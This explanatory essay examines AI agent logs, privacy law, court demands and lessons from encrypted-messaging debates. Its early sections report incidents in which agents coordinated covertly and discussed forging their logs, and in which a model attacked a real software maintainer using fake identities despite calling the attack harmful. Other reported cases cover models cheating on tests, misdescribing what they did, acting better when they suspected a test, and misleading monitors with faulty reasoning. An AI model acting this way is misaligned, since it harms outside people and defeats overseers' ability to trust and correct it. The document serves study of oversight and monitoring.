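OpenAI held all the evidence, and this shaped the inquiry. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The investigators could ask for data but could not query OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI could also redact the published report. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness, and say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced their judgement during drafting.

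Records alone did not produce a timely response. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A second alert followed on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to the intrusion. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on that summer's incidents: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." At OpenAI, though, part of the failure was that people had the alerts and did not connect them.

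### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had internet access by design. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

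On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Colleagues began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, quickly found the harmful code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Traffic metadata was enough to raise the alarm, but the alarm came three days after the behaviour began, and the team needed the trace to explain it. A service that handles private data could likewise keep the content closed until other evidence gives a reason to open it.

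AISI later used the transcript for an experiment, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team restarted the run just before the agent submitted the code. A long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The team added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while a program simulated every response, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

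With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Also adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. An investigator with only metadata, or only the request that submitted the code, could not have run this experiment.

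It is unclear why the model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but checking this would require details of how Anthropic trained it. The transcripts also contained sensitive information about people who had not agreed to take part, so AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers at each organisation read the full text, while a larger group worked from redacted copies.

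### How much content, and whose

Of these three cases, only the espionage campaign involved customers' data. OpenAI and AISI were studying their own tests. Their investigations are strong evidence that full traces are useful, but they do not show that customers should have to hand over their own traces.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another search of test data, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems during tests. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A 30-day retention limit would have erased the record of it about six months before they found it.

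Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious, so Claude had reviewed about 2.3 million transcripts for every incident. If a provider searched customers' runs this way, nearly all the private material it examined would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

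### The agent's own account

The replay of the Mythos 5 run is strong evidence against relying on an agent's account of its own conduct instead of reading the trace, since the model correctly described the attack as harmful and then carried it out. AISI's earlier study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports that models cheated in all of its capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that when the researchers asked the models about what they had done, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often presented forbidden actions as permitted.

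The reasoning that a model writes during a run can be more revealing. The agents at OpenAI openly discussed forging their logs, apparently assuming that nobody would check their reasoning. But reasoning that doesn't mention harm is only weak evidence that a run was harmless. In the AISI replay, explicit thoughts about harm appeared in only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

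The reasoning may also contain a bad excuse. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project included a file of instructions for AI coding tools. Human programmers use such files too, so the file was no evidence either way. A monitor that accepts an agent's stated reasons may accept such an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

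A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, which weakens the evidence further. In the replay study, models that thought they might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found more of this suspicion in newer Anthropic models, and think it may partly explain why one of them, Opus 5.5, behaved better than its predecessors. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the findings.

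AISI calls the broader property monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the features that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

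This makes privacy harder to protect. If tests predict less about how a model will behave, more of the evidence has to come from real use, and so from users' data. If the model's reasoning is less dependable, investigators have to rely more on tool calls, their results, and the separate records of banks, websites and other services. A bank's record of a payment, for example, stays the same even if the agent misdescribes the payment in its reasoning.

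### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Well before these incidents, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan et al., 2024) proposed three ways to obtain such evidence: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

With an agent identifier, the other party can tell that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance, such as a single chat session, much as every aircraft has its own registration. A website that receives strange requests could then find out whom to contact to have the agent stopped. The lack of such a system caused confusion in the investigation at OpenAI. The agents had invented their own names, and for part of the inquiry the investigators thought one leading agent's name referred to a phase of a project.

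Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks whatever breaks the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed for its July hacking exercise, and its general security tools detected the traffic only afterwards. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and was resuming most of its evaluations.

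Activity logs store some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later. A log might contain only the tools an agent called, or it might contain every word the agent read. Chan and his co-authors describe similar ranges, from mild to intrusive, for all three measures, and the more intrusive versions are generally more informative. They see a risk that the measures will harm privacy and concentrate power in whoever collects the information. When people run agents on their own computers, there is no separate deployer to apply the measures, so the companies that supply computing power or online tools might have to help.

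*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and a partly different group, moves from monitoring individual agents to building shared systems around them. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact with one another, and detect and remedy harm. One component would tie an agent to the identity of a person or company that can be held responsible.

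An agent can be bound to an identity without revealing that identity to everyone it deals with. A number plate lets a passer-by report a car without learning who owns it, and an agent's ID could work the same way, with a registrar holding the owner's name. The greater privacy risk comes from an ID that never changes, because a hotel, a pharmacy and a bank could use it to combine what they know about one person. A new ID for each session would avoid much of this risk. Determined attackers would remove either kind of ID unless services began to refuse or restrict agents without one.

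### Two agents on an encrypted channel

Conversations between agents seem the hardest to keep any kind of record of. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent negotiates with the timber merchant's sales agent over an end-to-end encrypted channel, and the two agents run on different providers' models. They agree on 40 cubic metres of oak. The furniture maker expects to pay $36,000, at $900 per cubic metre, but the merchant invoices it for $44,000, at $1,100 per cubic metre.

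The company that carries the messages can confirm only that the agents exchanged 31 of them between 10:02 and 10:09. But each agent has to read the other's messages to answer them, so the whole conversation exists in readable form at both ends. Either end can log it without weakening the encryption.

| Who | What they could record | Why the record might be missing or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | Its agent's full trace, including both sides of the conversation | It never turned logging on, or the trace reveals the highest price it would pay |
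| Timber merchant | The same conversation, with its own agent's reasoning | It deleted the trace, or the trace reveals the lowest price it would accept |
| Provider of either agent's model | What its model read and wrote | It promised zero retention, or private inference shuts it out |
| Carrier of the messages | Times, sizes and addresses | It never had the content |

The OpenAI case supports this. The investigators could often find the same message both on the board and in the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. If the agents had encrypted the board, the transcripts would still have contained much of what they told each other.

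If the purchasing agent runs inside a TEE, the code running in the TEE determines whether the furniture maker gets a copy before the machine wipes its memory. The provider can be denied access in either case.

A log from one end may not settle the dispute, because the merchant can claim that the furniture maker edited it. Signal's encryption is designed to make this claim easier. The recipient can verify who sent a message but could also have forged the evidence, so a third party can't rely on it. Companies whose agents make contracts would want evidence that a third party can rely on, and could have each agent digitally sign its final offer. The furniture maker could then show the signed price to a court and keep the rest of the negotiation private.

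In a dispute over price, at least one side usually wants the record disclosed. But suppose the sales agents of two rival merchants use the channel to agree to keep the price of oak high. Both merchants profit, and the customers who overpay do not know the conversation took place. Logging is as easy as before, but neither merchant has any reason to volunteer a log, and both have a reason to turn logging off. Access to the encrypted channel would give the authorities a copy of the conversation, though both merchants' systems could already have stored one. Without that access, a case against the merchants depends on whether either kept a record and whether anyone can make them hand it over.

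## What courts, police and regulators can require

The two oak merchants do not have full control over their records, because the law can require a company to create logs, keep the logs it has, hand them over, or delete them. Each of these demands has its own rules, which often bind different companies, so a demand that the company running the model cannot meet may still apply to the merchants.

### Logs that companies must create

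Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I adds AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the furniture maker's agent would not, because it only pays invoices.

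Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, logs from high-risk AI systems must help people notice risks, follow how the system performs after its release, and supervise its use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in camera footage. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems must work out which events to log. A recruitment agent might log each tool call and each applicant's score but keep no copy of the CVs. If hidden text in a CV had raised an applicant's score, an investigator could not find it in the log. It is unclear whether such a log would satisfy the Act.

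Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. A recruitment firm that builds an agent on OpenAI's model could therefore be the agent's provider, even though OpenAI runs the model.

Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. A company that runs an agent in a TEE and never receives the logs therefore has none to keep, but a deployer that receives them must keep them. Article 12 applies to the system itself, so a high-risk agent that deleted everything and gave nobody a log would violate it. None of these articles requires the company running the model to be able to read the log, so the TEE could encrypt it for the deployer.

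None of these logging duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change often, so whether an older agent is covered will often depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

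Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents. A provider must report no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

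The deployer of a private agent may be the only company able to notice an incident, and it must inform the provider immediately. Under draft guidance summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duty if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

The starting date for these reports is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which postpones three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 73. But those sections determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty covers little until they apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the postponed dates for incident reporting as well. Companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025.

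The United States has no general equivalent. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but not to log customers' runs. Older rules for particular industries have more effect on agents. Securities brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, and federal health privacy rules require hospitals and their contractors to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. These duties apply to the deployer regardless of what its AI supplier can see, so a broker whose agent emails clients through private inference must still keep the emails.

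### Data that companies must delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers personal data in any agent's records, whether or not the agent is high-risk. A company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Whoever decides why and how to process the data has the main responsibility, and for a workplace agent that is usually the deployer. So even with private inference, the GDPR applies to the deployer's own log if it contains thousands of other people's emails.

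A deployer can comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR when it keeps logs, at least for the first six months. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act's minimum gives companies a clear justification for a retention period that the GDPR leaves vague. The GDPR also lets a company refuse an erasure request when another law requires it to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim.

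Suppose a recruitment firm's agent screens 3,000 applicants in January 2028. The firm could log every tool call, score and human approval, keep the log for six months, and let only two named employees open it. If the firm already stores the CVs, the log could link to them instead of copying them, as long as the firm keeps them unchanged until the log expires. If one applicant complains of discrimination in May, the firm could keep the records relevant to that complaint and delete the rest on schedule in July. It would find it harder to justify keeping the logs for all 3,000 applicants for ten years in case somebody complained.

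The AI Act sets no minimum retention period for the furniture maker, so the company has to make its own case for keeping traces. The forged invoice took forty days to come to light, which supports keeping traces of payments for several months, but not keeping everything the agent read in the finance manager's mailbox.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a company's normal deletion schedule. *The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of its developer interface. It also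 covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, and the judge confirmed at a hearing that Enterprise was excluded. It also did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) traffic. OpenAI says it never stores those prompts and answers and so had nothing to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains. OpenAI says that the remaining data dates from April to September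 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can open it. OpenAI had promised to delete those users' data within 30 days, but instead had to store it with no fixed end date.

ZDR may not always excuse a provider from such an order. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to preserve and produce data that had existed only briefly in its servers' working memory. An ordinary ZDR provider also holds customers' prompts in memory briefly, and could start recording them without customers noticing. To do the same, a provider of private inference would have to change the code in the TEE, and careful clients would refuse to connect to the new version. Some governments claim the power to order such changes, as Britain does with its technical capability notices.

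### Twenty million conversations

The copyright case also shows how much a court may order a company to hand over. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs first sought a sample of 120 million conversations from the tens of billions OpenAI held. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed. In October 2025 it proposed instead to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. The magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

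The court accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found three protections sufficient: the small size of the sample compared with the whole, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting what the parties could do with the data. It also held that conversations with no copied journalism could be relevant, because they might support OpenAI's defence of fair use. OpenAI relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. The judge said that case was different because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI kept it lawfully.

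These protections would work less well for agents. A program can remove a name and phone number from a question about cooking, but an agent's trace might contain a year of someone's correspondence, which could easily identify the people in it even after their names and numbers were removed. Many of those people never chose to give OpenAI anything, so the judge's point about voluntary disclosure would also be weaker.

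In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) describe as anonymous and recently discovered in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the plaintiffs have since asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing tools that could search them. The accusation helps explain why a litigant might refuse to let its opponent do the searching. The court had still not ruled on the main copyright question by early November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

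Moving logs to a customer's servers may not keep them out of a lawsuit against the AI provider. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a suit against it could extend to logs stored there. US courts can order a party to produce material in its "possession, custody, or control", and control can include a right to obtain documents that someone else holds. A provider whose contract lets it retrieve customers' logs would therefore be more likely to be ordered to produce them than one that receives only alerts.

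### Chat histories as evidence

Investigators often get conversations without asking the AI company. In their *Washington Post* review, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect. Michael Price, a defence lawyer, told the *Post* that the logs in criminal cases often come from suspects who let the police look through their phones. Americans can generally refuse unless the police have a warrant, but Price says most consent.

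Police in Missouri suspected a student of damaging 17 cars. He let officers search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. In a civil case in Michigan, a tire salesman's lawyer volunteered a full search of his client's devices. The search showed that the salesman had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email, and the judge ordered him to pay part of his former employer's legal costs. Private inference would have protected neither man, because the conversations were on their own devices. Brave's assistant also stores its history on the user's device.

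Demands to the companies are fewer but growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. In most such demands, investigators already know whose data they want. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that instead sought an unknown user's identity. Investigators knew some of the user's prompts and required OpenAI to find out who had written them.

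Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2025) calls this a "reverse prompt warrant". That warrant concerned one specific user, and the center asks whether judges will also approve broader ones, and how far back OpenAI can search. A broad warrant might cover everyone who had asked how to disable a certain alarm, including locksmiths and worried homeowners. Such a search requires a central store of readable prompts, which neither zero data retention (ZDR) nor private inference leaves behind. These measures are therefore most effective at blocking broad searches, which are the most likely to expose innocent people.

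### A privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that the law should protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers. This protection, called legal privilege, lets a person refuse to disclose certain communications even to a court. Altman argues that people now take their most sensitive questions to AI, and that society already protects such questions when a professional answers them. Many users seem to assume they have more protection than they do. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports a survey by the privacy company DuckDuckGo in which 75% of respondents did not know or were unsure that law enforcement could subpoena their chats.

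Courts have so far not created a privilege for conversations with AI. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, asked Claude about possible defence strategies. Prosecutors obtained the conversations from his devices, and in February 2026 a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not apply. The *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026) from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, gives three reasons for the ruling: Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose the data, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Private inference might remove the second reason but would leave the other two.

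A narrower protection already exists for material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT. According to Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the court considered ChatGPT a tool, not a person, so using it did not end the protection as showing her work to the other side would have.

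The main objection to a general privilege is that it would hide good evidence. The Missouri student's messages were voluntary and accurate, and no doctor or lawyer was involved. Professional privileges also come with licensing, duties of confidentiality and penalties for breach, none of which applies to a chatbot. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, because a privilege would help it resist demands like those in the copyright case.

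Agents raise a further problem because privileges generally protect communications, not acts, and an agent's trace may record both within a few lines. A user's question about whether a payment would be legal might deserve protection, but the payment itself would not. A workable rule would also have to specify whether the employee or the employer could waive the privilege for an agent used at work.

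### Reporting without a demand

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it. This duty still applies under zero data retention (ZDR). According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company scans the images and files that customers submit and keeps suspected abuse images for manual review, as an exception to zero retention. But the statute does not require companies to search for the material, so a provider of private inference that cannot see its customers' images has nothing to report. Whether to require such scanning has been a central dispute in encrypted messaging.

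Providers mostly decide for themselves when to report threats of violence to the police. OpenAI uses software to flag conversations to human reviewers, who report a user if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In May 2026 it contacted the FBI about a Florida man who, according to police, had spent months telling ChatGPT how he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking and received eight years of probation.

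Before the mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the alleged attacker's account for violating its policies but decided not to report the conversations to the Canadian authorities. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised. The failure was in deciding not to tell anyone else. More visibility would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI already knew enough to close the account. Victims' families have sued, and OpenAI has said it will be more proactive about alerting authorities.

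A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms. In late 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. If one in a million were planning serious violence, that would be 800 people. Software that flagged all of them and one in 10,000 of the other users would also flag about 80,000 harmless people, so only about 1% of the flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms by reading the conversations. Without that review, a private service would have to send police many weak alerts, report almost nobody, or let its software disclose the flagged conversations.

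### When the provider holds nothing

If the two oak merchants' agents ran on private inference, the companies running the models could still supply account details, payment records and connection times. A competition authority could search the merchants' offices and devices, demand their internal records, and compare their price lists with the invoices their customers received. Banks could supply records of the payments. The AI Act would not have required either merchant to log the negotiation, because selling timber is not a high-risk use.

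The merchants' freedom not to create a log does not allow them to destroy one later. If a party to a US federal lawsuit deliberately deletes electronic records it had a duty to preserve, the court may instruct the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party. Setting an agent to keep no records before any dispute is foreseeable is much safer legally, and it leaves investigators with less evidence.

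Cartel law also gives a merchant a reason to keep a record. Competition authorities in the EU and the United States offer immunity or reduced penalties to the first cartel member that confesses and brings evidence, and a trace of the agents' agreement would be excellent evidence. If neither merchant has a trace, the authority may be able to show only that their prices rose together, which can happen without an agreement.

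## What the encrypted messaging debates showed

Since the 1990s, when strong encryption became practical on ordinary telephones and computers, police have faced companies that cannot hand over readable messages. Governments proposed several ways to read encrypted communications, and security researchers examined each of them in public. Much of what they learned applies to AI agents, but some of it does not, because an AI company supplies a machine that acts, whereas a messaging company only carries other people's words.

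### The authorities' case

Governments mainly argue that the same rules should apply to searches online and offline. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson who points out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and sees no reason to treat the online world differently. Strong encryption can block a search even when a judge has approved it. On this view, elected governments and independent judges should decide when public safety outweighs privacy, rather than technology companies through how they design their products.

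The most serious harm they cite is child sexual abuse. Levy and Robinson (2022), who were both technical directors at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, give British figures in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. In 2021 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such abuse, sent 102,842 of these to Britain's National Crime Agency, which referred 20,038 to local police. That year, over 6,500 people were arrested or attended voluntary interviews for offences related to child abuse, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not say how many of these cases began with a platform's report, because the data did not exist.

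Platforms find much of the child sexual abuse material they report by comparing images on their servers with a list of known ones, and end-to-end encryption makes that impossible. The count kept by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) fell from about 36 million reports in 2023 to about 29 million incidents in 2024, after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default. Some of the missing reports would probably have led police to a child in danger, but many would not have helped an investigation, since people who pass on viral images in disgust or as a joke seem to account for much of what NCMEC receives.

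The number of other cases that police lose to encryption is harder to establish. Blaze (2011), *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, looked at the US government's latest annual wiretap report at the time. Investigators had met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. That changed as encrypted messaging spread, and the federal courts' report for 2019 lists more than 400 wiretaps that investigators could not decrypt. The FBI also said that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, but admitted a year later that counting errors had greatly inflated the figure.

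### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls so well that nobody could practically tap them. The US government feared that criminals would buy it, and persuaded AT&T to use a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, relied on key escrow, in which the government holds a copy of the keys.

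At the start of each call, the chip sent an extra field containing the key for that call, encrypted under another key unique to the chip. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's key. Police with a wiretap order would record the call, use the extra field to identify the chip, and ask both agencies for their halves. With both halves, the police could recover the key for the call. An eavesdropper without the halves would still face strong encryption.

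The plan worked only if users could not leave out the extra field or send a useless one. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the chip's check on the field was too weak to prevent this. Someone could build a device that used the NSA's strong encryption but sent a field that the other chip would accept and that was useless to police.

NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, disagreed about how much this mattered. It replied that the design had met its basic objective, since users got very secure communications and police could still use lawful wiretaps. It added that the technology was voluntary and that without it most Americans had minimal privacy protection on the telephone. But a voluntary system gave criminals no reason to use it. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a stronger check, because the database of keys would have been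 a very attractive target and the chip made people pay for encryption that software could soon provide almost free. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip. By the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed its limits on exporting encryption.

### Exceptional access

The demand returned in the 2010s in a more general form. Political leaders in the United States and Britain wanted exceptional access, a built-in way for the authorities to read content that is otherwise encrypted, and left companies to work out how to provide it. The best-known reply is Neumann (2015), *Keys Under Doormats*, a column written with 14 other computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze. They raise three general problems:

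1. Secure services now delete each decryption key immediately after use, so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access would require someone to keep the means of reading them.
2. Every new feature can interact with others to create flaws, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test this one. Because police would use it in secret, outsiders would find it harder to test.
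3. The keys would become a concentrated target. Security engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but police want access too quickly for that.

The 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats" argues that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to giving police access to encrypted messages. If a British developer gives the British police access to its messaging app, and the app has users in China, the Chinese police may demand the same access. A company cannot easily decide which governments deserve access.

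Neumann and the other signatories do not oppose lawful surveillance orders. They ask anyone who proposes a mandate to publish technical requirements first, so that others can look for weaknesses in them. They also point to law enforcement's poor record of prediction. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. Instead, law enforcement gained better surveillance capabilities.

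The third problem has the clearest real-world evidence. Before 2015, Chinese hackers broke into Google and reached its database of surveillance targets. In 2024 a group known as Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese state, turned out to have broken into several American telephone companies. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the intruders had stolen call records, listened to a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. The agencies did not say that the intruders got in through the companies' wiretap systems, so the case is good evidence that such systems attract spies but weaker evidence that they let spies in. In December a senior CISA official advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

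### The silent participant

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018) tried to supply the missing details. They rejected a global key held by governments as "catastrophically dumb" and set out six principles, including that access should be targeted and legally authorised, that a person at the company should take part in every request, and that the public should know how often the authorities use the power.

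They then described one possible method, which critics called the ghost proposal. A messaging company normally tells each phone which keys belong to the people in a conversation. It could add a police key to a group chat and stop the suspect's phone from showing the usual notice that someone had joined. The messages would still be encrypted from end to end, but the police could read them too. They considered this no more intrusive than the telephone taps that judges and ministers already approve.

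A coalition replied in *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). It had 47 signatories, 23 of them civil society organisations (Franklin and Thompson, *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal*, 2019). The signatories welcomed the six principles but argued that the ghost proposal would violate several of them. Encryption protects a message only if the sender has the right person's key, and users rely on the company to supply it honestly. To deceive a few suspects, the company would have to rewrite software that everyone uses, so a mistake could expose every user. Other governments could demand the same function once it existed. People might also stop installing updates they no longer trusted, and so miss fixes for unrelated flaws.

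The ghost proposal avoids the stored keys that made Clipper dangerous, and it reaches only the conversations that the company is ordered to join. But it requires the company to lie to its users about who is listening, which conflicts with the principle that access should not change the trust between a company and its users. No major messaging company is known to have adopted it.

### Scanning on the phone

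In August 2021 Apple proposed scanning users' phones for known child abuse images. This is a form of client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) how Apple's version would have worked.

Child protection organisations would supply fingerprints of known images. Resizing an image would leave its fingerprint roughly the same. Apple would accept a fingerprint only if organisations in two different jurisdictions supplied it. The phone would compare the fingerprints with each photo being uploaded to Apple's online storage, but could not read the result. Apple's servers could identify matches only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. They would then run a second automatic check on low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and a person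 would review the copies before any report.

Apple had anticipated many of the objections, and Abelson and colleagues acknowledge the quality of the engineering. They still conclude that scanning every device amounts to bulk interception, whoever does the searching. They argue that once the software exists, only a policy decision keeps it from looking for other material, and many governments would want it to look for more. They also point out that users cannot inspect the list of images, since publishing the images would be a crime, and that adversaries can study the detector because it runs on the phone. Within 48 hours of Apple's fingerprinting code being published, people had made harmless pictures that matched the fingerprints of other images.

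Levy and Robinson answered all three objections in 2022. Organisations in several countries could maintain one consistent list of abuse images, with cryptographic evidence of its contents and private audits. A false match would have to get past several independent checks before a case reached the police. Offenders might disable the detector on their own phones, but a child whom an adult is grooming has no reason to. This last reply is the strongest, because it distinguishes offenders who cooperate with each other from an offender who approaches a victim. The answer on scope is less convincing, because an audit can show that the list contains only abuse images but cannot stop a legislature from later requiring a second list.

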